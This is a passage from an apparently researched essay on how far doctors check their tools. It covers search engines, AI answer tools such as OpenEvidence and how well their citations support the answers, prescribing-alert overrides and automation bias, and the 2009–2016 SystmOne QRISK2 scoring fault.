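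The experiment also measured how well physicians judge sources. After each search, they picked the three articles that mattered most to their answer. Of the 466 treatment studies and reviews they chose, 187 (40%) met basic standards of method, such as assigning patients to treatments at random. They could choose only from the first 20 results, which may not have included anything better. But the physicians had all signed up to a scheme in which doctors rate new research, so they were probably better at judging sources than most physicians.

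Searching can also make people more confident. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students*, students who used Google raised their share of correct diagnoses from 64% to 76% and their average confidence from 4.9 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale. McKibbon and colleagues cite an earlier study of 33 emergency medicine residents whose confidence rose sharply after they used Google. The residents gave more correct answers, but also slightly more incorrect ones.

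### From a list of links to a written answer

A doctor using a search engine sees the name of each site and has to choose one before she can read it. If she clicks on a national guideline instead of a discussion forum, she has judged the source, perhaps without thinking of it as a check. One of the 18 GPs interviewed for *A mixed methods study on medicines information needs and challenges* (Campbell, Braund and Morris, 2021) described doing this on purpose. He said he sometimes used Google and would "just make sure that I come up with a reputable site".

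Unlike a search engine, an AI answer tool gives a doctor the answer before she looks at any sources. She can include details of a patient's case in a question to OpenEvidence, and it returns a summary of the research with linked references, according to the product review *OpenEvidence*. The software picks the sources, and she can act on the summary without looking at any of them.

Doctors may respond by judging the product once instead of judging each answer. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, and a self-described AI sceptic, told The New York Times that he was reassured because OpenEvidence draws only on high-quality, peer-reviewed work. He began by asking it factual questions and now treats it as "a consultant, a thought partner". Doctors have always trusted good textbooks in this way, with reason, but editors approve a textbook before anyone reads it. An AI answer tool writes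 a new answer for each question, and that answer may misstate a paper even when the paper comes from an excellent journal.

UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who judges sources for a living but could not assess OpenEvidence's sources or how well it searched, because access required a clinician's registration number. An OpenEvidence press release announces EvidenceGrade, a feature that rates the quality of the published evidence for every answer. A doctor who relies on this grade no longer judges the evidence herself, which was the last remaining part of the work she used to do when she chose a link.

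This happened quickly in the United States. By OpenEvidence's own count, about 65% of American doctors used its tool in April 2026, in almost 27 million clinical encounters, according to NBC News' *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. Lohr (2026), in *Have a thorny medical question?*, reported that executives at Mount Sinai, a New York health system with 9,000 doctors, learned from the company that a third of those doctors were already regular users.

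### How often the citations support the answer

Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references, a problem the specialised tools seem to have largely solved. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in reply to 150 questions and could not confirm that any was fabricated.

When a general chatbot answers from memory, its references can be hard to check. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a test in which four general models answered questions about 36 rare-disease scenarios without searching the literature. None produced a single PubMed reference number that led to a relevant paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave authors and years instead, which look credible but can be slow to trace. One such reference, "Wolfe et al., 2016", matched more than 600 papers, and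 the researchers estimated that tracking down a reference like that takes two to five minutes. Rare diseases are a hard test, and a chatbot that can search the web would probably do better.

Even when a cited paper is real, it may not support the sentence that cites it. Lotan and colleagues did not test for this. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies, reports that the tool sometimes misinterpreted evidence it had cited accurately. SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of language models more generally, found that half or more of their medical answers were not fully supported by the web sources they cited.

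That last figure comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who tried to make checking easier in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 language models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, asked them 222 invented clinical questions, and told them to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. A doctor could then check each claim without opening anything else. Another language model, whose judgements the team had compared with people's, decided whether each quotation supported its whole claim.

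Most of the models could quote accurately, but the quotations often supported only part of the claim. In the best systems, the quotations fully supported 72% to 78% of claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37%.

Suppose the GP with the gout patient gets advice from an AI answer tool to lower his dose of colchicine because of his kidneys and to avoid combining it with one of his other drugs. The guideline quotation underneath covers only the kidneys. Because she sees the right drug and the right problem in it, she can easily miss that it doesn't support the advice about combining drugs.

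When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose from 37% to 85%. So most of its claims probably agreed with the guidelines, but a doctor who read only the original quotations could not have known that.

### How often clinicians open them

No published study appears to have counted how often clinicians open the citations in an AI answer. The suppliers could presumably count clicks, but a clinician might click on a citation without reading the paper.

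Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that people who saw an AI summary at the top of a Google search very rarely clicked on the sources it cited. Doctors may behave differently, because a doctor choosing a treatment has more at stake than most people using Google, but she also has less time. If tracing one vague reference takes two to five minutes, checking an answer with three of them could use up a nine-minute consultation.

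Doctors' satisfaction with a tool is a poor substitute for this missing figure. Ben Shitrit, Idan and Volevich had physicians rate answers to real medical questions, and their satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature the answers cited.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had doctors check passages from the sources an AI tool cited. They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the tool's answer and the passages. They had to say whether each passage supported the tool's answer before they could keep or change their own. They judged about 61% of the passages supportive, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

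In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the tool was wrong. When physicians rated none of the passages as supporting the tool's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they rated at least one as supportive, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 (35%). These numbers are small, and the groups are based on the physicians' own ratings, so the comparison cannot show that the passages changed their minds. Questions on which a wrong answer looks well supported may also be harder. Still, the gap is wide, and it suggests that reading a citation can make automation bias worse when the passage is about the right disease or drug but does not settle the question.

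These physicians were also checking more than they would at work, because they could not skip a passage and the relevant sentences were already highlighted. But Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so the physicians could not favor reputable sources over doubtful ones, as doctors had learned to do with Google.

The harm was nonetheless smaller than in the PubMed experiment.

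| What the physicians did | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered again without searching | 44 of 746 (6%) | 35 of 368 (10%) | McKibbon and colleagues |
| Searched PubMed | 41 of 222 (18%) | 84 of 218 (39%) | McKibbon and colleagues |
| Read an AI answer and its citations | 23 of 521 (4%) | 110 of 215 (51%) | Chanda and colleagues |

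The two studies used different questions, and most of the dermatologists were experienced specialists answering questions in their own field with a tool that was usually right. The table therefore can't show that AI answer tools are safer than PubMed. But many physicians who searched the research themselves also misjudged what they found, so the table doesn't support the idea that doctors were careful readers before they had AI tools.

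No study has shown whether doctors now judge sources less than they used to. There are reasons to expect that they do, chiefly that they no longer have to choose a source before reading. The 2005 logs give a rough figure for how often GPs checked a second source after finding an answer, but nobody has produced a matching figure for AI answers.

### Telling the patient

In 2006 Tang said that doctors who use a search engine to reach a diagnosis should tell their patients. Chin asked two American doctors about this. Andrews already told her patients when she looked up a condition in the examination room, which she did if she had not seen it for a couple of years and wanted to check that she was still right. Kevin Pho, an internist in New Hampshire, was unsure. He saw nothing shameful in using Google, but he did not tell patients when he consulted other tools, such as the textbook *Harrison's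 Principles of Internal Medicine*.

Tang's advice was one researcher's opinion, emailed to a trade newspaper. There is no sign that it became an oversight norm, and no one seems to have surveyed doctors about whether they followed it.

The limited evidence suggests that some GPs preferred to search out of sight. Half of the New Zealand GPs whom Campbell and colleagues interviewed used Google as one way to answer questions about medicines. One said that googling would sometimes be easiest but "I don't think that goes down well with patients", and that patients complained when other doctors did it. Another GP said quite a lot of people objected to GPs looking things up because they expected a doctor to know everything, but she thought checking was safer for the patient and was "getting more acceptable".

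In the Scottish survey by MacWalter and colleagues, 97% of the GPs who replied said they mostly used online resources when they were alone. This shows little about whether they hid their searches from patients, because the survey was about professional learning, much of which GPs did at home in the evening.

According to an NBC News headline, few patients know about the AI answer tool OpenEvidence, but nobody appears to have counted how often doctors mention it to them. If most doctors don't, they may be doing what they did with Google. Researchers have never shown that doctors commonly told patients about their searches, so there is no basis for claiming that the practice has faded.

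Patients probably hear more about AI scribes than about answer tools, since 63% of the scribe users in the August 2025 survey routinely asked for consent. They probably ask because a scribe listens to the patient, so using one without asking feels like making a secret recording, whereas a doctor can type a question into an answer tool without the patient noticing. No earlier survey included the same question, so we can't tell whether that share is rising or falling. A patient who is asked for consent learns only that software is listening, and may still assume that the GP writes the note, or at least reads all of it.

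Pho compared Google with a textbook, much as one GP compared her scribe with a Dictaphone. The textbook comparison was reasonable for a web search on a few symptoms, but it is weaker for an AI answer tool, because the doctor may type in the patient's age, test results and other drugs and get advice specific to that patient. If any of those details are wrong, the advice may be wrong too, and the patient is often the person best placed to notice. If the GP had let the gout patient watch her type her colchicine question, as Andrews did with her searches, he could have told her about a medicine she had left out.

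## Drug databases and prescribing alerts

Prescribing software checks every prescription, including the ones a GP feels sure about, while a search engine or an AI answer tool responds only when a doctor asks it a question. Researchers have often counted how many prescribing warnings doctors ignore, but there is much less evidence on how far doctors rely on the software when it gives no warning.

### From the formulary to the automatic warning

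Suppose the GP wants to prescribe colchicine for her gout patient while he is taking clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can raise colchicine levels dangerously. If she has only a printed formulary such as the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard British guide to medicines, she has to suspect a problem, find out what else he takes, find the right page and decide how the warning applies to a man with poor kidney function.

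A drug database on a handheld device or website finds the entry a clinician needs, and its publisher can update it more often than a book. If it includes an interaction checker, the clinician can enter a patient's drugs and the software checks them against each other. The clinician still has to think to use it and enter a complete list.

Prescribing software takes over both of those jobs, using the patient's record. She still has to keep the record complete, judge each warning and notice dangers the software doesn't cover. The last is the easiest to neglect because nothing on the screen reminds her to do it.

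Doctors were already describing computer-typed prescriptions in the 1980s, and such prescriptions are now the norm in UK general practice, according to *Computerized order entry, clinical decision support and safer prescribing* (2017). In 2010, the King's Fund, a health think tank, was still proposing that GPs should be able to show that they used reference sources such as the current British National Formulary (BNF) as well as computerised hazard alerts.

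A GP can choose to consult the BNF, but whoever buys her prescribing software chooses the source of its warnings. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes a Seoul hospital where the warnings came from a commercial database that the supplier updated every month. Staff who use these systems may know little about how good the warnings are. For *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*, researchers asked staff at Australian hospitals how effective their alerts were. Of the 17 who answered, two were positive, seven neutral and eight negative, but none offered any evidence. One of the two positive answers relied on the publisher's reputation: "I believe their documentation is thorough."

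Drug references can list different interactions. *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, 2025) reviews nine studies of GPs' experiences. In one of them, Australian GPs complained that their software missed interactions listed in printed textbooks. A GP who relies on the software alone is unlikely to discover such a gap. It is unknown how many GPs still compare two sources.

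### What an override looks like

Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it and carry on with the original order. University of Edinburgh researchers filmed eight GPs using their prescribing software in 112 consultations. The GPs issued 132 prescriptions, and the software produced 117 alerts, 55 of them about safety. Pulse's *GPs only act on 2% of computer prescribing alerts, says study* reports that the GPs acted on three alerts and did not change any prescriptions.

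The timing of the alerts in the films may explain this. Over half of the discussion about the problem and its treatment took place before the GP used the computer to prescribe. By the time an alert appeared, she had usually agreed the treatment with the patient, and sometimes she had explained how to take it and printed a leaflet. Acting on the warning would have meant reopening a decision with someone who was about to leave. These GPs had formed their own view before seeing the alert, which is usually good practice, but they had also committed themselves to that view in front of the patient.

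Eight GPs are a small sample, and their software was basic even for 2013. Tony Avery, a GP and professor who studies prescribing errors, told Pulse it was unclear whether the GPs had ignored anything serious.

Many alerts are worth ignoring. MDDUS's *Red alert*, an article from a medical defence organisation, mentions one that urged caution in patients under 18 when the patient was 60. But GPs also skip alerts they don't disagree with. One GP quoted by Gani and colleagues described facing six or seven reminders, working through three or four, and then reaching one about anticoagulation (drugs to prevent clots) that would add another five or ten minutes. "So you leave it," the GP said. A count of overrides would include both alerts without distinguishing between them.

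### Overload or habit

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians get more information than they have time to sort through. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond to an alert at first but stop noticing it as it becomes familiar. Desensitisation is more relevant to how checking fades as a tool becomes routine.

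The team analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. The software had shown them about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician saw about four alerts per consultation. MDDUS estimates that processing an alert takes seven to 14 seconds, so reading them all properly would have taken roughly half a minute to a minute per consultation.

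The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, and that rate could hardly fall further, so the clearest results are about reminders.

Those results support the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional one they received per consultation. This is a relative fall, so a clinician who accepted 20 reminders in 100 would be expected to accept 14. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats.

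Clinicians with more patients or more consultations a year were no more likely to dismiss reminders. This is only weak evidence against overload as the cause, because an annual total is a poor measure of how rushed a clinician is. A part-time GP may have few consultations a year and still be rushed in every one.

Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians rather than experimentally changing the number of reminders, so the 30% figure is an association. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder once dismissed later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time. They may have stopped reading it, or they may have had a good reason the first time that still applied.

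The team tested for desensitisation by following six reminders introduced during the study. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. It did so for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, and it probably fell because many patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

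This is useful but limited evidence against the idea that clinicians inevitably stop responding to an alert as it becomes familiar. None of the six reminders was a drug warning. The health centres had also used the same record system since 2003, so many of the clinicians may have been tired of reminders in general before any of these six appeared.

Two other studies did find a decline. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) tracked 178 physicians for 36 weeks as their software prompted them about patients who might suit a clinical trial. The physicians responded to about half the prompts at first. According to Health Data Management's *Study*, the response rate then fell by 2.7% every two weeks before levelling off at about 35%. That looks like partial desensitisation, but a prompt about recruiting for research is easier to put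 off than a warning that a drug may harm someone.

Cha and colleagues studied 2.7 million drug warnings shown to 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital over an 18-month period after it introduced a new record system. The warnings appeared as a line of text under the prescription and did not block the doctor's work. Doctors overrode 62% of them. The override rate began to rise after a year, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

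Overrides could have risen after a year of use because doctors had grown used to the system, or because they were overloaded with warnings. The number of warnings also increased after the first year, and the doctors who received the most warnings tended to have the largest increases in overrides.

Overall, the evidence for overload is stronger, at least in primary care. How a GP responds to alerts probably depends more on how many she gets, and how many of them are pointless repeats, than on how long she has had the software. If so, the decline is not inevitable as the tool becomes routine, and a practice that keeps adding alerts can cause it in the first month.

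### Why a high override rate may be good care

Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched prescribers on three cardiac wards at a London teaching hospital. The paper's summary says they overrode 69% of 199 alerts, but its tables list only 119, of which they overrode 77 (65%). These rates are less alarming than they sound, because the alerts were prompts to review antibiotics or assess the risk of blood clots, and many came at the wrong moment.

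Prescribers overrode the clot-risk prompt 14 times out of 15 on ward rounds and 6 times out of 19 at other times. Junior doctors explained that the round would have moved on to the next patient before they could finish the assessment, so they did it in the afternoon. The morning's override was recorded as an ignored alert even if the doctor completed the assessment later.

The same prompt also caused errors. It reappeared for each medicine, and prescribers had to either complete the assessment or press an override button and give a reason before they could continue. One doctor forgot to press the button while entering a long list, so the patient's potassium replacement was never prescribed.

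*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert used in American primary care for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it more than half the time. The most common reasons they gave were that they would first repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, which are sensible steps before starting a drug.

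Acceptance figures can also be misleading. Clinicians in that study signed only about a third of the preselected orders they accepted from the alert. In one case, a patient wrote that her medication list included losartan, a blood pressure drug she had never taken. Her doctor replied that it had probably been a misunderstanding and removed the drug from the list.

Making alerts impossible to override would harm some patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. But one alert that was very hard to override delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. The alert was meant to stop doctors from combining the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic.

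This does not mean that most overrides are careful decisions. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that 76% of surveyed physicians found alerts helpful, yet 55% admitted dismissing them unread. Dismissing an irrelevant alert unread does not harm the patient, but a doctor who does so would have dismissed an important one just as quickly.

Few researchers have examined individual cases, which is necessary to tell good overrides from bad ones. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts. Only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate, and only one defined alert fatigue in measurable terms. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring it as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The New York and Seoul studies cannot meet that standard because neither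 team judged which overrides were appropriate.

### When the software gives no warning

The record shows when a GP overrides an alert, but not when a GP skips looking up an interaction because no warning appeared, so researchers have had to study these missed checks in experiments.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient had a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time. The warning software was off for three patients and worked correctly for another three. For the last three, it gave no warning about the dangerous drug and a false warning about a safe one.

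| Warning software | Cases in which students missed the dangerous drug | Cases in which students left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

The software prevented most of the errors when it worked. But when it failed to warn students, they did much worse than they had with no software at all, even though they had the same drug reference and had watched a video on how to use it. The team had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check.

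Students also left out the safe drug in nearly two-thirds of the cases with a false warning. Automation bias therefore led to errors of both omission and commission. Interrupting the students, or giving them a longer list of drugs and more facts about the patient, made no clear difference to either kind.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) used logs of when students opened the drug reference to measure how much they checked. In cases where students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time in it when the software was off, 27% when it was wrong and 18% when it was correct. Students who spent a larger share of their time in the reference tended to make fewer errors.

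When the software was wrong, 46% of the students who opened the page on the dangerous drug still prescribed it, compared with 35% when the software was switched off. Some presumably skimmed the page or looked for confirmation that the drug was fine. A practice that counted how often its GPs opened the BNF would therefore overestimate how many errors they were likely to catch.

Another analysis of the experiment found that students who missed the dangerous drug were under less mental strain than those who spotted it. Those who missed it seem to have put in less effort because they thought the software had already done the work. This differs from the overload that Ancker and colleagues found, since the students did not face a large number of warnings.

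The size of the effect may be different in general practice. Students have little experience of prescribing, and no real patient was at risk. Every time the software missed a dangerous drug, it also gave a false warning about another drug, which may have reassured students that it was working. But the software was wrong for half the patients it covered, so a GP whose software rarely seems to fail has more reason to trust it than these students did.

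In an earlier experiment by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, GPs chose drugs for invented patients and could change their choices after seeing the software's advice. They switched from a right choice to a wrong one in 5.2% of cases, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019). This figure can't be compared with the students' much higher error rates, because the GPs had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and because 5.2% is a share of all cases, including those in which they were wrong to begin with.

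### Ignoring warnings and trusting silence

Doctors dismiss most of a system's warnings and still rely on it to catch their mistakes. These habits can be consistent, because a warning and the absence of a warning are not equally reliable.

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous. The software warns about eight of these, and also about 192 that are safe.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total | How often the software is right |
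|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 192 | 200 | 4% |
| No warning | 2 | 798 | 800 | 99.75% |

These numbers are invented, but software that warns about every conceivable risk will produce a similar pattern. The GP learns, correctly, that a warning is usually a false alarm and that a prescription without one is almost always safe. Ancker and colleagues mention a related idea from psychology, probability matching, in which people adjust how often they respond to a signal according to how often responding is useful.

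If she always acts on those lessons, however, she misses all ten dangerous prescriptions. She dismisses the warnings on eight of them and never checks the other two, which have no warning. Reading each warning would catch most of the eight. The other two are harder to find, because she would have to look up 400 prescriptions without warnings, on average, to find one of them, and no GP has time for that. She can reasonably limit these checks to cases that give her reason to worry, such as an unfamiliar drug or a patient with poor kidney function, provided she still notices those cases when no warning appears.

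GPs in the Australian study that Gani and colleagues reviewed thought there were too many alerts, but one said that, although the alerts could be irritating, "you can relax a little bit more" because there was no need to remember everything. The same focus groups had complained that interactions were missing from the software, so GPs may go on relying on a system even when they know it has gaps.

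Doctors want software partly so that they don't have to remember everything themselves. Medlock, Eslami and colleagues (2017), in *For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why?*, asked 28 Dutch GPs about 20 rules for prescribing to older patients. When the GPs wanted the computer to support a rule, they said 60% of the time that they might otherwise forget it. When they didn't want support, their usual reason was that they could easily recognise when the treatment was needed, and they cited frequent software mistakes only 7% of the time.

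A GP's daily experience does little to correct this trust, because she sees every false warning but rarely hears about a missing one.

Better software would not remove the problem. GPs interviewed in Portugal for *Supporting medication reconciliation in primary care* suggested AI systems that would warn them as they prescribed without causing alert fatigue. If such a system cut the 192 false alarms to 20, more than a quarter of its warnings would be right, and GPs would have good reason to read them. But they would also have more reason to trust the system when it gave no warning, and Lyell and colleagues caution that this would make its remaining failures harder to catch.

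Even a perfect drug database can't warn about a medicine missing from the patient's record. If a hospital clinic gave the gout patient his clarithromycin and its letter hasn't reached the practice, the GP's screen will look the same when she prescribes colchicine as it does for a safe prescription. She would have to ask him what else he is taking to find out about the clarithromycin.

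## Risk calculators and prompts inside the patient record

Interaction warnings can fail when a medicine is missing from the record, and risk calculators depend on many more inputs. *Cardiometabolic health, prescribed antipsychotics and health-related quality of life* lists the inputs to the 2015 version of the QRISK2 calculator, including age, ethnicity, weight, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, family history and several diseases. A GP who types these in has to look at each one, but her record system can fill in most of them, which lets her get a score without looking at any.

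### The software GPs ignored

British GPs made little use of the first software that advised them on treatment. A Newcastle University centre developed the software, PRODIGY, under a government contract, and it displayed guidance when a GP entered a diagnosis code. Robin Beaumont, the main researcher in its first two phases, reported in 1998 that GPs used it about seven times a week and asked to bypass it 88% of the time. He recalled those figures in *Effect of computerised evidence based guidelines* (2003), a set of letters to the BMJ by Emery and others, and complained that his report had been suppressed.

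The letters were about a trial of similar software. Eccles, McColl and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of computerised evidence based guidelines on management of asthma and angina*, recruited 60 practices in north east England where at least half the doctors already used a computer during consultations. Half the practices got on-screen guidelines for asthma and half got them for angina, so each group was the other's control. The software read the patient's record, offered a choice of scenarios and suggested what to do.

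The tool had no effect on prescribing, any other aspect of care or patients' health. For much of the trial, the median number of times GPs went beyond its first screen was zero.

Rousseau, McColl and colleagues (2003), in *Practice based, longitudinal, qualitative interview study of computerised evidence based guidelines*, asked users why. Most comments were negative. GPs complained that the guideline appeared at the wrong moment, was awkward to use and was not much help, and they preferred sources they could consult when they chose. The design was part of the problem, because a GP could not reach every part of the record from inside the guideline and had to start again if she left it. Ian Purves, who led PRODIGY's development and was an author of the trial, wrote in the BMJ letters that the trial software's major shortcomings soon became apparent but that the trial's method did not allow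 them to be fixed.

These GPs were hard to persuade, but their resistance is poor evidence that GPs used to check the tools' inputs. A GP who closes a guideline at the first screen hasn't looked at which entries in the record made it appear.

### Scores as part of the job

Three Rotterdam researchers suggested in the same letters that the GPs in the trial had lacked an incentive. The Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays practices for meeting clinical targets, later gave GPs one. Ford and colleagues give the example of a payment for having reviewed the blood sugar control of patients with diabetes in the past 12 months. The record system reminds the GP what is due, and templates (on-screen forms for a particular condition) guide her through it. One GP they interviewed welcomed prompts for diabetes because there were "17 things to do" and it was easy to miss two or three. The templates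 also fill the record with coded entries that other software can use.

QRISK became routine with official backing. Its developers published the first version in 2007 and QRISK2 in 2008, according to *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*. In 2014 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the NHS, recommended that GPs use only QRISK2 for patients aged up to 84. It also lowered the ten-year risk at which GPs should consider a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, from 20% to 10%. NHS Health Check's *QRISK®3 Explained* says everyone aged 40 to 74 who attends one of the service's check-ups should have a QRISK score.

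*Factors predicting statin prescribing for primary prevention* found that GPs usually recorded no QRISK2 score after a cholesterol test. When they did record one, it was the strongest predictor of whether they prescribed a statin, and their prescribing was twice as likely to follow the guidelines. Without a score, they seemed to rely mainly on total cholesterol and whether the patient had diabetes. GPs who record scores may already be more inclined to follow guidelines, so the score may not explain the whole difference. But the finding suggests that ignoring the calculator leads to worse prescribing, and that a wrong score could easily change a patient's treatment.

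Filling in fields automatically from the patient record made the calculator quicker to use. A GP told Ford and colleagues that, with most fields already filled in, there might be little to do but "click a couple of boxes". In their 2021 paper, they advise developers to fill in as much as possible from the record. By then, automatic filling had caused one of the largest known software faults in British general practice.

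### Wrong scores from 2009 to 2016

About 2,600 practices used SystmOne, a record system whose maker, TPP, had built QRISK2 into it. SystmOne stored diagnoses as CTV3 codes, but QRISK2 used Read 2 codes, so TPP needed a table to translate between them. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some codes were left out before it integrated the calculator, and that translation errors added to the problem.

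In an invented case, a woman has rheumatoid arthritis, which raises her cardiovascular risk, and her GP has coded it correctly. If the table omits that code, the calculator treats her as someone without arthritis and gives her a risk of 8% when it should be 11%. That puts her below NICE's threshold, so her GP doesn't offer her a statin. If the table translates a code into the wrong disease, a GP could prescribe a statin unnecessarily.

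David Geddes, NHS England's head of primary care commissioning, told GPs in a letter, *QRISK2 review process*, that scores might be wrong if SystmOne had filled in the calculator from the record, or if a practice had used QRISK2 scores in a search to identify patients. The fault did not affect scores if a clinician had cleared the calculator and typed everything in, and it did not affect the online version of QRISK2.

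TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 per practice. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical software, confirmed that scores could have been too high or too low but said the overall risk to patients was low. Geddes wrote that tests suggested old and new scores differed fairly little on average, and that the main danger was to patients whose score had crossed a treatment threshold.

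TPP calculated the new scores from each patient's latest data, so comparing them with the old scores does not isolate the effect of the fault. A score might have risen from 9% to 12% because the 2010 score was wrong or because the patient was six years older. Neither Geddes nor the MHRA said how many patients had missed a statin or taken one they did not need.

### How the fault came to light

NHS England credits TPP with identifying the error in April 2016 but does not explain what led the company to look. TPP alerted practices to the scale of the problem on 29 April. Pulse reported that the first lists contained around 20 patients for each GP partner and covered only scores since October 2015, although the fault went back to 2009.

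Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that, according to GP leaders, pop-up messages in SystmOne had been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months. It is unclear how many GPs read those messages or stopped using the calculator because of them. A pop-up was a poor way to tell doctors, because they dismiss so many prescribing alerts unread. TPP disabled the calculator in May on the MHRA's orders. The MHRA said it would investigate whether the calculator should have stayed in use for so long after the first problems emerged. By 9 June the calculator was working again, and TPP told Pulse that it had been externally validated.

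### Why a GP would hardly notice

The wrong scores looked plausible. GPs would question a risk of 90% in a healthy woman of 50, but they can't tell from experience whether a patient's risk is 8% or 11%, which is why they use a calculator. Missing data would not have alerted them either. When the researchers using the 2015 online version left out test results that were unavailable or more than a year old, QRISK2 substituted values predicted from the patient's age, sex and ethnicity and still produced a score.

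She could not have learned of the error from her patients' outcomes either. Suppose 100 of them have a true ten-year risk of 12%, but the calculator gives each of them 8%. If she followed all 100 for ten years, she would see about 12 have a heart attack or stroke, instead of the eight she would expect from their scores. That would be only weak evidence of an error, because even if the scores were right, chance alone would produce 12 or more about one time in ten.

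She also had no second score to compare it with. An earlier score from the same calculator could contain the same error, so the two could agree and both be wrong. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA investigates problems with cardiovascular risk calculator used in GP practices* (2016) reported that the MHRA sent GPs to the QRISK website while the SystmOne version was out of use. A GP could have used the website earlier to test a few scores, but that would have meant entering every risk factor again to check a calculator that seemed to be working.

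GPs may have been able to see some of the inputs. Clearing the fields and retyping them gave a correct score, so the error had probably reached the fields themselves. A GP who knew that her patient had rheumatoid arthritis might have spotted that the calculator had not picked it up. But an empty box looks the same whether the patient doesn't have the disease or the software has failed to find it, and she would have had to look for a missing disease instead of checking the ones listed. When a practice searched its records for patients at high risk, staff would probably not have seen the individual fields at all.

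The formula for when a check is worth the effort therefore supports testing by TPP but not checking by the GP. A GP who glances at the score will catch almost none of these errors, and she doesn't have time to retype every patient's details. TPP could have entered the same few hundred invented patients, with every relevant disease code, into both SystmOne and the website, and that one test could have protected patients in all 2,600 practices.

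### Half the practices had not opened their lists

Once the practices had lists of affected patients, they no longer had to detect the errors themselves. NHS England told them to first review patients not on a statin whose score had been below 20% and was now 20% or higher, and those who should have been on a statin because of another condition. Many reviews needed only a look at the record or a phone call.

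Even so, Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reported that about half of the affected practices had not opened their lists when NHS England raised the matter with the GPs' negotiating committee. Andrew Green, a GP on the committee, agreed that a practice that hadn't looked "would be difficult to defend". Presumably fewer practices had finished reviewing their patients than had opened their lists. Some patients on unopened lists may have had a new score anyway at a routine appointment.

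The delay is weak evidence of indifference, because practices were arguing at the time about who should pay for the extra work, and TPP had told them it would be small. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) eventually offered £6.50 for each affected patient, with money from TPP. Practices had until 31 May 2017 to review the records and claim, and until 31 October to start any treatment. An average practice could claim about £650, and all practices together could claim about £1.7 million. No figure for how many practices claimed appears to have been published.

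Some of the errors could no longer be undone. If a patient had started a statin because of a high score and now scored below 10%, the GP could not tell whether the old score had been wrong or the statin had lowered the patient's cholesterol. Matt Kearney and Huon Gray, two of NHS England's national clinical directors, suggested in advice attached to Geddes's letter that GPs explain this uncertainty and let the patient choose whether to stay on the drug or try without it. Those who stopped would get a new score every year.

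### No evidence of an earlier habit

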